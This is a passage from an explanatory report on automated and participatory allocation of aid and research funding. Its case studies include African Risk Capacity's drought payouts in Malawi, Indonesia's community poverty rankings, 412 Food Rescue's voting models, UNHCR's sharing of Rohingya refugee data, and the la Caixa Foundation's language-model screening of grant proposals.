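In its reply to ActionAid, African Risk Capacity denies that it negotiated the payment or made it as a favour, and says that the corrected data triggered it. That is accurate for the amended policy, but the company's members first had to approve the amendment, which they did unanimously. The payment therefore depended on the consent of other governments, including the two that had financed the insurer.

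A week before the announcement, Germany, one of the two, was still insisting that the case must not become a precedent for negotiating payouts. This concern was reasonable, because if policyholders can reopen the terms after a bad season, the insurer cannot know what it owes, and influential countries may get better treatment. Limiting reviews to factual errors in the inputs would avoid much of this danger, especially if the contract said who would decide and by when.

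The farmers had no standing because the government was the policyholder, and the villagers Reeves met knew nothing about the insurer. A woman whose maize had died could not dispute the estimate of 20,594 or make a claim if her government chose not to. Yet she knew what she had planted, which was the information the model needed. Parts of the government knew too. They had expected a dry year, advised farmers to plant fast-ripening maize and supplied the seed to about 1.8 million people, according to e-Pact. The farmers followed that advice, but the model assumed they had planted slower-ripening maize.

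### The insurer's defence and its reforms

African Risk Capacity objects that ActionAid judged the whole scheme by one season in one country. After the 2014 drought in the Sahel, it paid $26.3 million to three governments that had paid $8 million in premiums. It says the model's results there matched actual conditions. It also argues that pooling risk costs less than each country saving separately, because drought rarely strikes the whole continent at once.

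Reeves replies that Malawi would have done better to put the premium into a contingency fund or into support for farmers. He cites a cost-benefit analysis, requested by the insurer itself, which concluded that insurance is the wrong way to finance losses that occur at least once every five years. Malawi's policy covered a one-in-five-year drought. This objection is stronger than the maize error because better data would not remove it. But a fund can also run out in its first bad year, and the insurer doubts that governments with large deficits would leave the savings alone.

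African Risk Capacity's *Planned Improvements in Quality Assurance and Control to Africa RiskView and Customization* (2017) lists changes the insurer made or planned after Malawi's case. These included routine tests of how much the results change when an input changes, a checklist for critical data, and reviews of each country's settings by outside experts. The insurer also sought to bring farmer groups into the national working groups. Farmer groups' involvement might have exposed the maize error before the season began, but it would not have given farmers a right to challenge a result.

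In 2019 the insurer adopted principles for basis risk, under which it pays when an independent assessment confirms that the model missed a disaster. It aims to settle such cases within four weeks. The principles were tested in 2021, when a satellite rainfall dataset deteriorated and the model missed a severe drought in four insured West African countries. Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues (2024), in *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity*, explain that the insurer had to wait for the American agency responsible for the data to confirm the fault, and then negotiate with its reinsurers. Mauritania's government learned in November 2021 that a payment was coming and received it in July 2022.

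Payments were slow even where the model had not failed. For 16 drought payouts between 2020 and 2023, the median time from the end of the season to payment was 116 days. Excluding the countries where the model had failed, it was 68 days. The insurer's target is 30 days from the trigger. Much of the delay came from approving each government's spending plan, a safeguard on how it would use the money. The evaluators recommend approving more of the plan before the season, which would keep the safeguard and shorten the wait.

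Malawi declined to renew its policy for 2016–17 but later returned. In June 2022 it received $14.2 million, about a month after learning that a payment was coming. Aid first reached people in November, no earlier than in a comparable crisis without insurance. Ward and colleagues followed five payouts in detail, and only one produced faster help. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP), which held a separate policy for Mauritania, used that payout to distribute cash in May 2022, a month before its usual season. For most of the payouts in their wider sample, Ward and colleagues found no monitoring documents for reviewing how governments had used the money, although the insurer's guidelines require progress updates and a final report.

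Malawi received another $11.2 million for the 2024 drought, according to *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (AP, 2024). Ghana's first payout, for a drought in the same year, was $2.86 million for about 109,000 households, or roughly $26 each. Officials did not hold the presentation ceremony until December 2025, according to *Ghana gets USD 2.86m ARC Drought Insurance Payout to support farmers* (Acquah, 2025). *ARC to 'draw lessons' after Ghana payout takes seven months to reach* (Gale and Delaney, 2026) reports that the money took seven months to reach drought victims.

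### Releasing aid on a forecast

UN agencies and charities now trigger payments even earlier, before a flood, storm or drought does its damage. They call this anticipatory action. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026) counts 146 activations in 54 countries in 2025, which released almost $120 million, or about $12.50 for each person reached. WFP's *Anticipatory Action Year in Focus 2025* gives the agency's own total as more than 6.3 million people in 47 countries.

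Officials exercise most of their discretion before the forecast arrives. National working groups agree on triggers, actions and funding. An interview in allAfrica's *COP30* explains that when a forecast meets the threshold, the agency sends an activation notice that unlocks the money. When the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) finances a plan, the Emergency Relief Coordinator, the UN's most senior humanitarian official, endorses the fund's support (CERF, 2025).

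After that point, someone might override the trigger to stop a payment because local observers doubt the forecast, or to release money because the forecast missed a disaster. Either override brings back the judgement, and some of the delay, that the trigger was supposed to remove. African Risk Capacity's principles require an independent assessment for missed disasters, which is easier to do after a harvest than in the few days before a storm.

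Forecasts also add basis risk. Feinstein International Center's *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity* describes a policy for drought-prone parts of Malawi and Zambia that pays when forecasts predict a drought. The rainfall forecast may be wrong, and even an accurate one may not predict the harvest, as Malawi's case showed.

Agencies usually accept some false activations because they believe early help is worth the occasional mistake, an approach they call "no-regrets." Suppose that three droughts occur in ten seasons and each activation costs $5 million. A cautious trigger releases money only in two of the droughts, at a total cost of $10 million. A more sensitive trigger releases money in all three droughts but also in two normal seasons, at a total cost of $25 million. Helping in one more drought therefore costs an extra $15 million. The money from the false alarms still reaches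 poor households, but it may not be there when the next drought comes.

Evaluations cannot yet show where the payout threshold should be set. Ward and colleagues note that people in pilot schemes fared better when aid came early, but that these studies were few and small and typically lacked randomised or similarly strong comparisons. Studies that cover only people who were paid also cannot count missed disasters. Evaluators would have to visit places where no payout was triggered, as the researchers in Malawi did after the government refused to accept the model's result.

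## Asking recipients: villages in Indonesia, a food charity in Pittsburgh, refugees in Bangladesh

Nobody asked Malawi's farmers which maize they had planted until the drought model had failed. Other organisations ask people about a rule, or a use of their data, before applying it. Indonesian villagers ranked one another from richest to poorest, people connected with a food charity in Pittsburgh trained models to vote on where donations should go, and the UN's refugee agency says it asked Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh before their details went to Myanmar's government. Their answers are harder to interpret, since people can accept a list they had no part in making, or agree to something they fear.

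### Cards on a string

In 2005 and 2008, Indonesia's national cash programme paid about $10 a month to 19.2 million households. People protested so strongly about who was chosen that more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part. The government's statistics office then worked with economists to test other ways of choosing recipients. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) reports the experiment, which covered 640 subvillages (neighbourhoods of about 54 households) in three provinces. Each selected household received a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage.

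The researchers randomly assigned each subvillage a method. In 209 of them, officials went door to door and recorded 49 facts about each household, such as its type of roof, whether it had a motorbike and how educated its head was. A proxy means test then used these facts to estimate the household's consumption. It was the same kind of formula as in Togo and about as accurate.

In another 214 subvillages, residents met to rank households from richest to poorest. A facilitator hung a string across the room to represent the ranking and drew name cards in random order. He asked which of the first two households was better off, then placed each new card by comparing it with those already on the string. The residents usually agreed. The government had fixed the number of payments beforehand, but neither the residents nor the facilitator knew the number, so nobody could aim to put a friend just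 inside the limit.

The remaining 217 subvillages combined residents' rankings with the formula. Residents ranked everyone. Officials then surveyed the lowest-ranked households, one and a half times as many as the government could pay, and the formula chose among them.

The researchers judged the results against consumption data they had already collected from a sample of households. They counted a household as poor if it consumed less than about $2 a day per person, adjusted for local prices.

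| | Formula | Residents' ranking | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households wrongly paid or refused | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Poor households refused | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Very poor households refused | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Non-poor households paid | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Complaints in the comment box, per subvillage | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Complaints to the subvillage head | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Heads who called the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
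| Administrative cost per subvillage | $146 | $65 | $166 |

In a subvillage of 54 households, the formula misplaced about 16 and the residents about 18. The difference could be due to chance, and most of the residents' extra mistakes involved households near the poverty line. In a simulation with payments as large as the national programme's, the formula cut the poverty rate from 33.9 to 31.5 per cent, and the residents' ranking cut it to 32.0 per cent.

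The experiment did put the formula at a disadvantage, because the government had fixed how many households to pay in each subvillage. Residents can say who is poorest among them, but a formula can also tell whether those people are poorer than a family in the next district. If the experiment had allowed such comparisons, the formula's error rate would have been 6 percentage points lower than the residents'.

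### Why people preferred the less accurate list

When the researchers asked residents privately to rank other households, the answers contained information about consumption that the formula lacked. But residents also cared about other things. Among households with the same consumption per person, they ranked a widow's household about 11 percentile points poorer than others. They ranked large families as better off than small ones, presumably because a large family can share a stove and a roof. Whether the residents or the formula made the errors depends on whether poverty is judged by the government's measure or the residents' own.

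The rankings fit this explanation. The residents' list correlated more closely with neighbours' private rankings (about 0.75) than the formula's list did (0.51). It also agreed better with what people said about their own poverty. Its correlation with measured consumption was lower, at about 0.39 compared with 0.45 for the formula's list.

Tiredness also explains some of the errors. The meetings took an average of 1.7 hours, and households considered last were about 5 percentage points more likely to be selected for payment than those considered first. Splitting a long list of households between two evenings might remove much of the problem.

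Greater satisfaction is weaker evidence of consent than it seems. In half of the subvillages that held meetings, the head invited at most seven people, such as teachers and religious leaders. Satisfaction was no lower there than in subvillages where everyone could attend. Alatas and colleagues infer that people were content either with the list or with knowing that local people had made it. Most residents may therefore have accepted a decision they had not made. Nobody asked them which of the three methods they wanted, or whether giving $3 to some households was the right way to spend the money.

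The mixture was the worst choice. It cost the most, made about as many mistakes as the residents' ranking, and left interviewed households no more satisfied than the formula did. One likely reason is that the facilitator told people at the start that officials would check their ranking. The check was meant to stop local leaders from helping their friends, which rarely happened in these subvillages.

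### Could leaders or a majority capture the ranking?

The small invited meetings directly tested whether leaders would steer payments to their relatives. If they had, those meetings should have made more errors than the open ones, but the error rates were the same. Across the subvillages that ranked their residents, leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to be paid than under the formula, whatever their actual consumption. The small meetings seem to have reduced this disadvantage without giving leaders an advantage.

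Residents ranked ethnic minorities slightly poorer than other households with the same consumption, which made the minorities more likely to be paid, even though a majority could have used the meeting against people it disliked. Holding meetings in the daytime raised the share of households represented by women by about 10 percentage points, to 49 per cent, but did not change the results.

These findings are reassuring about one round of small payments. The researchers argue that $3 mattered to people, and mention that more than 20 died in a 2008 stampede when a wealthy person offered the same sum as charity. Still, a leader has much more to gain from a monthly payment that lasts for years, and more time to learn how to influence the meeting. The researchers leave open whether capture would grow with practice. A government that adopted the method could keep the number of payments secret and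 compare each year's list with a sample survey.

Another option is self-targeting, in which households identify themselves as poor and officials then check. A later report by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, also called *Targeting the poor*, describes a trial in 600 villages that included this method. Self-targeting reached poorer people than the formula did and cost less to administer.

### Models that vote in Pittsburgh

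412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and canteens in Pittsburgh and asks volunteers to drive it to shelters, food pantries and other such organisations. An employee called a dispatcher decides where each donation goes. A dispatcher could handle more than 100 donations on a busy day and often chose whichever organisation was convenient, so 20 per cent of the organisations were getting 70 per cent of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a system meant to share the food more evenly by following a rule that the people involved had made themselves.

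Only 23 people took part, and 15 of them finished. They were donors, volunteers, employees and staff of the organisations that receive the food. Each answered 40 to 50 questions on a computer about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. One might be 10 minutes' drive away in a fairly prosperous area, and the other 30 minutes away in a poor one. The descriptions also gave the number of people served, local income and access to fresh food, and how recently and how often each recipient had received food. Juries in Deep Funding, a scheme that pays for open-source software, make similar comparisons.

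The researchers used the answers to calculate how much weight each participant gave to each fact. Suppose a volunteer's weights add 3 points for every 10 percentage points of poverty and subtract 2 points for every 10 minutes of driving. A pantry 30 minutes away where 40 per cent of people are poor scores 12 − 6 = 6. A pantry 10 minutes away where 20 per cent are poor scores 6 − 2 = 4, so the first ranks higher in her model. The method assumes that people sometimes contradict their own weights, and that they are most likely to do so when two scores are close.

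Participants could also write their own scoring rules, test them and answer more questions. Of the 15 who finished, ten chose the model learned from their answers and five chose the rule they had written. One man preferred his own rule even though it predicted 76 per cent of his later choices, compared with 90 per cent for the learned model. He thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers.

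When a donation arrives, each model ranks all the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With three options, a model's first choice gets two points, its second gets one and its last gets none. Here is an example with five models:

| | Shelter | Food pantry | After-school club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models rank shelter, pantry, club | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two models rank pantry, club, shelter | 0 | 4 | 2 |
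| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Three of the five models rank the shelter first, but the pantry wins because no model ranks it last. The Borda rule therefore gives a minority some protection against a majority with a fixed favourite.

The models had unequal votes because participants thought influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. With three employees and eight recipient organisations, each employee's model had about five times as many votes as a pantry's. Participants favoured the staff because they thought staff understood the whole operation. The charity would keep much of its control under these weights, and a dispatcher would still make the final choice from the top twelve.

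### Fairer on paper

Lee and colleagues ran the combined system on records of 1,760 past donations. The less-favoured half of the organisations would have received about 20 per cent of the donations, compared with about 5 per cent under the dispatchers. The median poverty rate in the areas served rose from 18.3 to 21.6 per cent, while the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. Inequality fell from 68 to 42 on the Gini index, where 0 means that every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means that one organisation gets them all.

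Choosing at random would have brought it down to 32, so greater equality did not require a vote. The models' distinctive contribution was to favour poorer areas without making drives longer. The models were also compared only with the dispatchers' habits, so a formula written by the staff alone might have done as well. A simulation also cannot show whether a pantry would have accepted the food or a volunteer would have collected it.

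The participants said in interviews that involving several groups made the system fairer and increased their trust in it. Eight also felt more sympathy for the charity, some because they had found the decisions so hard. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight the staff gave to poverty, income and access to food, although she still thought the system fair. Her distrust seems reasonable, since she had learned what the staff's priorities were. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, and found that many did not.

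Nobody who eats the food took part. The researchers relied on pantry staff to speak for these people because, they said, the charity had no contact details for them and they usually did not know where their food came from. Almost all the participants were white, and the average household income among those who reported it was $65,700. The project is better described as consulting the people who run and supply the service than as obtaining the recipients' consent.

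The researchers planned to put the system into use, but the tool that dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue now have, Suggested Nonprofits, appears to be simpler. It grew partly out of research with Lee. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, it removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then ranks the others higher if they are nearby or have not received a donation recently. The description includes no votes by participants' models. The tool also leaves out local food insecurity, part of what the disappointed volunteer cared about most, because the data do not cover every area where the platform operates.

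It may still have helped. Writing on behalf of the platform in *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge says that the quarter of organisations with the fewest donations have received twice as many since it was introduced. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, since organisations tend to recover after an unusually bad spell. Volunteers have also gained a better way to report problems. *RescueLens* (2025) describes a language model that sorts their comments for the charity's staff and suggests which donors and recipients to contact. In tests, the model found 96 per cent of the problems, and 71 per cent of the comments it flagged did describe a problem.

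### What Rohingya refugees agreed to

More than 800,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people whom Myanmar denies citizenship, have fled to Bangladesh since 2016. In June 2018 the Bangladeshi government and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, began jointly registering them, recording fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and details of their families and former homes. Each refugee over 12 received a Smart Card, which people in the camps need to get food, health care and other aid. By early 2021 Bangladesh had sent at least 830,000 names to Myanmar for its government to decide who might return, and Myanmar approved about 42,000.

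UNHCR and the refugees give different accounts of what staff asked. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees for *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021). All but one said that staff had told them to register for the card and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. One man later noticed that his receipt had a box about sharing his data with Myanmar, and that someone had ticked "yes" without asking him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The one refugee whom staff did ask said he agreed because he needed the card and did not think he could get it otherwise.

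Twenty-one of the refugees interviewed later learned that Myanmar had approved them for return, and all 21 went into hiding in other camps. Bangladesh had not forced anyone back by the time of the report. UNHCR said it had found no harm to refugees from the data sharing, but those who left their shelters out of fear had already suffered some harm.

UNHCR's *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) says that staff asked refugees separately for consent to share their data for aid and to share it with Myanmar, counselled them in their own languages and confirmed each family's consent at least twice. It also says that families who refused to share data with Myanmar still received cards and the same aid. The agency had a serious reason to collect the data, because most Rohingya lack documents proving that they come from Myanmar, and a record of their former homes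 could support their right to return. UNHCR conceded to Human Rights Watch that a more thorough explanation might have helped in some cases.

Twenty-four interviews cannot show how often staff failed to ask, especially since most interviewees were on the approved lists. But UNHCR's public messages had been confusing. In November 2018, when refugees were protesting against the registration, a UNHCR official told Reuters that the registration was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR later said Reuters had left out the context. The agency also told Human Rights Watch that it had not carried out the full data protection assessment its own policy requires.

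Later research supports the refugees' account. Hossain, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *The ejajot of Rohingya refugees in the age of digital humanitarianism*, held seven focus groups and drew on interviews with 12 refugees. *Ejajot* is a Rohingya word for permission given willingly to someone you trust. None of the refugees felt that anyone had obtained their *ejajot*. Many alleged that officials had informally told people who resisted that they would lose their rations or be unable to work in the camps. The refugees were recalling events that were several years old, but they described the same fear as the man in the earlier interviews.

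### Agreement when refusal may cost food

Suppose one mother in the camp wants Myanmar to have her details because she hopes to reclaim her house, and another is terrified of the idea. Each believes there is a small chance that her children will lose their food if she refuses. The danger from Myanmar is uncertain and perhaps years away, but the children have to eat this week, so both women agree. An official who sees the same tick on both forms can tell that the families need food, but not what either woman thinks of sharing her data.

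UNHCR's promise that refusal would not affect aid could solve this problem only if the refugees believed it. They had to judge it from inside a camp, where the people asking the question were also registering them for rations. In *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, Rahman recalls warning in 2017 that refugees might think their aid depended on giving data.

UNHCR said that the vast majority agreed, but it did not say how many refused, a figure that would be useful evidence. About 880,000 Rohingya were living in Bangladesh, so if the lists contained only people who had agreed, roughly 94 per cent agreed. Such a high rate is surprising because the refugees had protested partly out of fear that their data would be used this way.

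An agency could make refusal safer by handing over the card first and having different staff ask for consent to share data with Myanmar some weeks later. Human Rights Watch recommends keeping the two exercises separate and letting people withdraw consent. UNHCR warns in its own handbook against combining registration with sign-up for return, though it says this rule does not cover eligibility checks. GiveDirectly offers a comparable protection by visiting the households of people who withhold their phone records.

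Hossain and colleagues wonder whether such standards are realistic when hundreds of thousands of people have arrived within weeks. Their interviewees valued *ejajot* but did not seem to consider its absence pressing. That is a fair reason to register people for food quickly and explain the details later, but a weaker one for sending their data to the government they had fled, which could have waited. Delay matters more here than in most disputes over aid because a tribunal can order an agency to pay missed benefits, but nobody can take back data once Myanmar's government has it.

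### What participation can replace

When the people affected by a rule help choose it, their judgment can replace an official's guess about what matters. Indonesia's government could not learn from a survey whether a widow needs help more than a couple with the same level of consumption, nor could the Pittsburgh charity learn from one how far a volunteer should drive to reach a poorer district. People who live with the results have a better claim to settle such questions than a programmer does. They also need some power over the answer, which Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients lacked.

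Participation is a poor substitute for an appeal. A woman may agree that widows should come first and still lose her payment because her neighbours wrongly believe that her son sends her money. The researchers in Indonesia put out complaint cards only after the list was final, so the cards measured discontent but could not correct mistakes.

Asking recipients cannot replace an audit either. Nobody at the Indonesian meetings could have seen that late cards did better. The researchers found out because they had shuffled the order. Stanford University (2026) reports a similar discovery at Feeding America, a network of American food banks. Its software offered each donation to one agency at a time and gave that agency 90 minutes to reply. Small agencies often let offers pass because nobody was free to check the system or collect the food. Their silence was treated as a lack of interest, much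 as a refugee's tick was treated as consent. To avoid waste, the software then made more offers to agencies that were likely to accept.

Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Using Data Science to Get Food and Volunteers Where They're Needed Most* explains that the researchers' new rule gives each agency a level of need based on the area it serves and makes several offers at once. Agencies now have only 45 minutes to reply, which could hurt the smallest ones again unless the extra offers make up for it. It would make sense to ask them whether they would prefer more offers or more time.

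It also matters who can change the system afterwards. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes combining models from many contributors and suggests the Borda rule as one way for them to make joint decisions, but its researchers assembled and ran their own systems centrally. In *Designing for Proactive Accountability* (2026), Katzman, Green and Dillahunt studied Detroit's food sovereignty movement, which wants communities to control their own food supply. They object that the rules for new technology usually come from above and leave marginalised communities with little power until after the harm has happened. In Pittsburgh, the participants spent hours on the project over a year, but nothing obliged the charity to keep their models or to ask them before adopting a different ranking. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people grow tired of being consulted when nothing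 changes as a result. An organisation could avoid this by agreeing at the start which decisions the participants will control, and for how long.

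## Language models that screen grant applications: the "la Caixa" Foundation and others

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, uses language models to pick out weak biomedical proposals, which it can then reject before specialists review them. It trained the models on the scores that reviewers had given to earlier grant applications. Its CaixaResearch Health programme awards about €25 million a year in Spain and Portugal, with up to €500,000 for a single organisation and up to €1 million for a consortium. The programme usually receives 500 to 700 applications a year and funds roughly one in twenty.

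As with the imagined heating foundation, applicants have no right to a grant but can expect the funder to read their applications properly. Much of the argument over screening is about whether a funder that uses a language model to screen applications is reading them properly.

### From old scores to a rejection

Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe the system in detail in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. They all work for the foundation or for two companies that supplied the technology, but they are franker about its faults than most operators. Under the ordinary procedure, about 200 outside experts score proposals from 1 to 8 for quality, methods, potential impact and team. About 80 proposals then advance to panel interviews.

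To build the screen, the developers collected the full texts of past proposals and divided them into three classes by score. In 2023 the bottom class contained proposals scoring below 5.54, and the top class those scoring above 6.19. The developers then trained three small language models, specialised in biomedical writing, to predict a proposal's class from its text. These models sort documents instead of producing text. The models receive no criteria, and Foundation staff told reviewers that they rely only on statistical similarities to earlier proposals.

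The three classes are close together. If three reviewers give a proposal 5, 6 and 6, its average of 5.67 puts it in the middle class. One point less from any of them would lower the average to 5.33 and make the proposal a training example of a bad one. The models therefore learn partly from chance differences in scoring.

The system flags a proposal for removal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. In a 2022 trial, at least one model did so for 216 of 546 proposals, and all three did for 116. Requiring agreement nearly halves the number of flags, but it protects good proposals less than it would if the models were independent. If each model wrongly flagged one good proposal in ten and their errors were independent, all three would wrongly flag only one in a thousand. But the models were trained on the same scores, and two are versions of the same model, so they probably share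 many errors.

Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then look at each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, the proposal goes to peer review with the rest.

### The 2022 trial

The foundation ran the trial alongside its normal selection process without letting it affect the outcome. Every proposal still had a full review, so the foundation could see what happened to the proposals it would otherwise have removed.

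The checkers restored 30 of the 116 flagged proposals, and none of the 30 reached the interviews. The screen would have rejected the other 86, one of which won a grant. At a success rate of about 5 per cent, 86 proposals picked at random would have included about four winners. The models and checkers together did better than that, but they would still have rejected a project worth up to €1 million.

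The human checkers also made a mistake of their own in the trial. The foundation had given them 13 proposals that no model had flagged and told them the pile was mixed. They rejected one that went on to win a grant.

Both of these winning projects differed greatly from what the programme usually funds. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that the models may flag a proposal because it is new rather than poor. They expect the checkers to rescue such proposals, but the checkers missed both of these in the trial.

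### What the live figures can show

The foundation began removing proposals in 2023. The figures for a later round come from Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

| | 2022 trial | 2023 | Later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 546 | 493 | 714 |
| Flagged by all three models | 116 | 98 | 122 |
| Restored by the checkers | 30 | 35 | 46 |
| Removed (on paper only in 2022) | 86 | 63 | 76 |
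| Share of applications removed | 16% | 13% | 11% |

In the later round, 638 proposals went to peer review and 34 received funding. The screen therefore reduced the specialists' reading by about 11 per cent, which saves little money. Selection costs about 3 per cent of the programme's funding, or €750,000 on €25 million. Even if peer review accounted for all of that, an 11 per cent cut would save about €80,000, before subtracting the cost of the models and of having two people check 122 proposals. The foundation cares more about its reviewers, who are hard to find and had complained about receiving immature proposals.

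We cannot tell from these figures whether the foundation rejected the right 76 proposals, because nobody reviewed them in full. One of its staff, Bouzón-Arnáiz, says that the screen removes proposals with "no chance of being finally selected", but one of the 86 it picked out in the 2022 trial had been selected. Of the 638 proposals that were reviewed, 5.3 per cent won grants. At that rate, about four of the 76 would have won. At the trial's rate, about one would have, though a single selected proposal is too little to estimate a rate from.

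The restored proposals provide indirect evidence in the screen's favour. Of the 35 that the checkers restored in 2023, only one reached the interviews, and it did not win a grant. The checkers had presumably restored the most promising ones, so the 63 they left out would probably have done even worse. But the checkers had chosen not to restore the winning proposal that the screen would have excluded in 2022.

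Mistakes could also build up over time. The developers retrain the models every year and, according to the article, removed proposals will count as examples of the bottom group even though no specialist has scored them. If the screen rejects a good but unusual project this year, it may become more likely to reject similar ones next year, and nothing in the records will look wrong. The foundation could check for this by sending 15 of the rejected proposals, chosen at random, to full review each year without telling the reviewers which they were. That would use up a fifth of the saving. Britain's DWP does something similar with requests for benefit advances.

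### The two checkers

The foundation also relies on the checkers to comply with EU data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The checkers have real authority, since either can restore a proposal without the other's agreement, and they used it in the two live rounds to restore more than a third of the flagged proposals.

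The people who check the proposals flagged by the algorithm have limited time and information. The foundation wants only a quick check, because a thorough one would amount to peer review. At a workshop after the trial, the checkers said that knowing an algorithm had flagged a proposal might prejudice them against it. The foundation replied that if they did not know, they would have to review everything fully. It also told them that rejecting a good proposal is worse than sending a weak one to peer review, because the good proposal may be lost, while the weak one wastes some reading time. This advice is sensible, but checkers will find it hard to get better at following it, because in a live round they never find out when they have rejected a proposal that would have been funded.

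The developers run a model again on each section of a proposal separately, and on the whole proposal with one section missing, then chart which sections are strong and which are weak. In one published example, the score rose when they left out the section on ethical and social matters. That result would be of little use to an applicant, because it would not show what was wrong with the section and would wrongly suggest writing less about ethics. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues regard poor explanations as the system's major limitation.

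### No appeal

The foundation tested its system against ethics guidelines that a European Commission expert group published in 2019. It looked for bias by gender, geography and other characteristics in past reviews and found no systematic pattern. The models receive no personal details about applicants, but the checkers worried that the models might learn to prefer certain applicants, such as native speakers, from their writing style. Amsterdam's Smart Check had shown that a model can pick up such a bias indirectly. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest comparing the share of women among flagged applicants with their share of all applicants, but they do not publish this comparison.

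Their main concern is that a rejected applicant cannot contest the decision or use the checkers' comments to resubmit. They think the screen leaves her worse off than the foundation's ordinary peer review, which has no appeal either, because the people who confirm the rejection read the proposal only superficially and have an incentive to agree with the algorithm. In peer review, a specialist has at least considered the proposal. In 2024 the foundation had already decided to use the screen systematically but was still exploring how to provide redress.

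The applicant has lost only a small chance of a grant, much less than a researcher loses when officials cancel an existing grant, as American officials did with the help of ChatGPT. So a one-page appeal to a third expert who does not know about the flag might be enough. If half of the 76 rejected applicants appealed and the expert restored eight proposals, the foundation would still avoid 68 full reviews.

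It could also give people a real choice by letting them opt out of the screen when they apply. This would protect anyone who knew their project was unusual. But applicants with weak proposals would have the same reason to opt out, and if most of them did, the screen would save very little.

### How much reviewers disagree

Many of the checkers doubted that the screen was worth the effort. Someone suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass an initial check. The foundation rejected the idea because about 30 per cent of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature, and because it considers the interviews essential.

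Its own figures give the idea some support. In 2020, the average finalist moved 3.79 places in a ranking of 12 between the written review and the panel. Random shuffling would have moved them 3.97 places on average, so the written scores were almost useless for predicting how the panel would rank the finalists. The finalists had all scored well and the interviews added new information, so the written scores may still separate good proposals from bad ones. But the models learned to predict those scores, so they are unlikely to predict the panel's decisions any better.

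Reviewers elsewhere disagree even after funders ask them to settle their differences. *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte*, an article on the Croatian news site srednja.hr, covers a September 2026 report by the complaints commission of the Croatian Science Foundation. Reviewers often kept their original scores, and their averages sometimes remained six or more points apart. On a single criterion, two reviewers might give a project 5 while a third gave it 2, causing it to be rejected.

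These disagreements are a good reason to experiment with language models. If two panels would choose different winners, an applicant rejected by a model cannot assume that experts would have chosen her. The disagreements also affect how a funder should test a model. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder of research, plans to compare an AI system's conclusions about past applications with the decisions UKRI made, according to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*. Suppose that a panel chooses 20 of 100 applications, and that the AI and a second panel would each agree on only ten of them. The AI would then match the first panel's choices as well as other experts would, even though it missed half of them.

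Mistakes by a model would affect applicants differently from mistakes by panels. If panels wrongly reject a good project half the time, at random, a researcher who applies three times has a one in eight chance of being rejected every time. A model that gives low scores to her way of writing may reject her every year. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues require their models to give the same proposal the same result each time, which is normally a virtue but makes a mistake harder to escape. They also hope that other funders will adopt the screen, so she could face the same mistake at each of them.

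### Can a language model judge research?

Science|Business reports the objection that language models cannot understand research proposals or explain their decisions. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which models struggled to assess research quality even when the differences were obvious to people. Models have since improved so much that this result is a poor guide to the best current ones. The foundation's screen is also a narrower tool, and improving it would not determine who is accountable for a rejection.

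Researchers can test a model without relying on reviewers' scores by damaging a proposal and checking whether the model's assessment changes. OpenTrain summarises a study that did this with six proposals to a British research council. The researchers altered qualities such as the funding, the timeline, the team's competence and the clarity of the writing. A competent reviewer should object, for example, if the budget is halved but the work stays the same. The study compared a model that read the proposal once, a model that analysed it section by section, and a group of simulated experts. Such a test can show that a model misses faults, but it cannot show that the model would recognise an original idea.

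With about £200,000 from UKRI, the Open University is testing language models in four roles: removing weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, combining other reviewers' opinions, and scoring separate criteria such as originality. According to KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*, the team has access to unfunded as well as funded applications, which is valuable because a funder cannot tell what it has missed by studying only the applications it funded.

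### Applications written with AI

Funders are considering language models partly because applicants are using them. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* reports that applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that the number of UKRI grants has halved in seven years while applications have risen by more than 80 per cent. Together, these changes imply that the success rate has fallen by about 70 per cent.

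The European Research Council (ERC) received 7,710 applications for its latest Starting Grants, 60 per cent more than the year before, partly because it had opened them to many more researchers. In ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*, Mari Moora, a vice-rector of the University of Tartu who has served on an ERC panel, calls AI a major factor. She says the average quality has not risen, but she recognises AI-written proposals partly by how dull and unoriginal they are, so she would miss any good ones.

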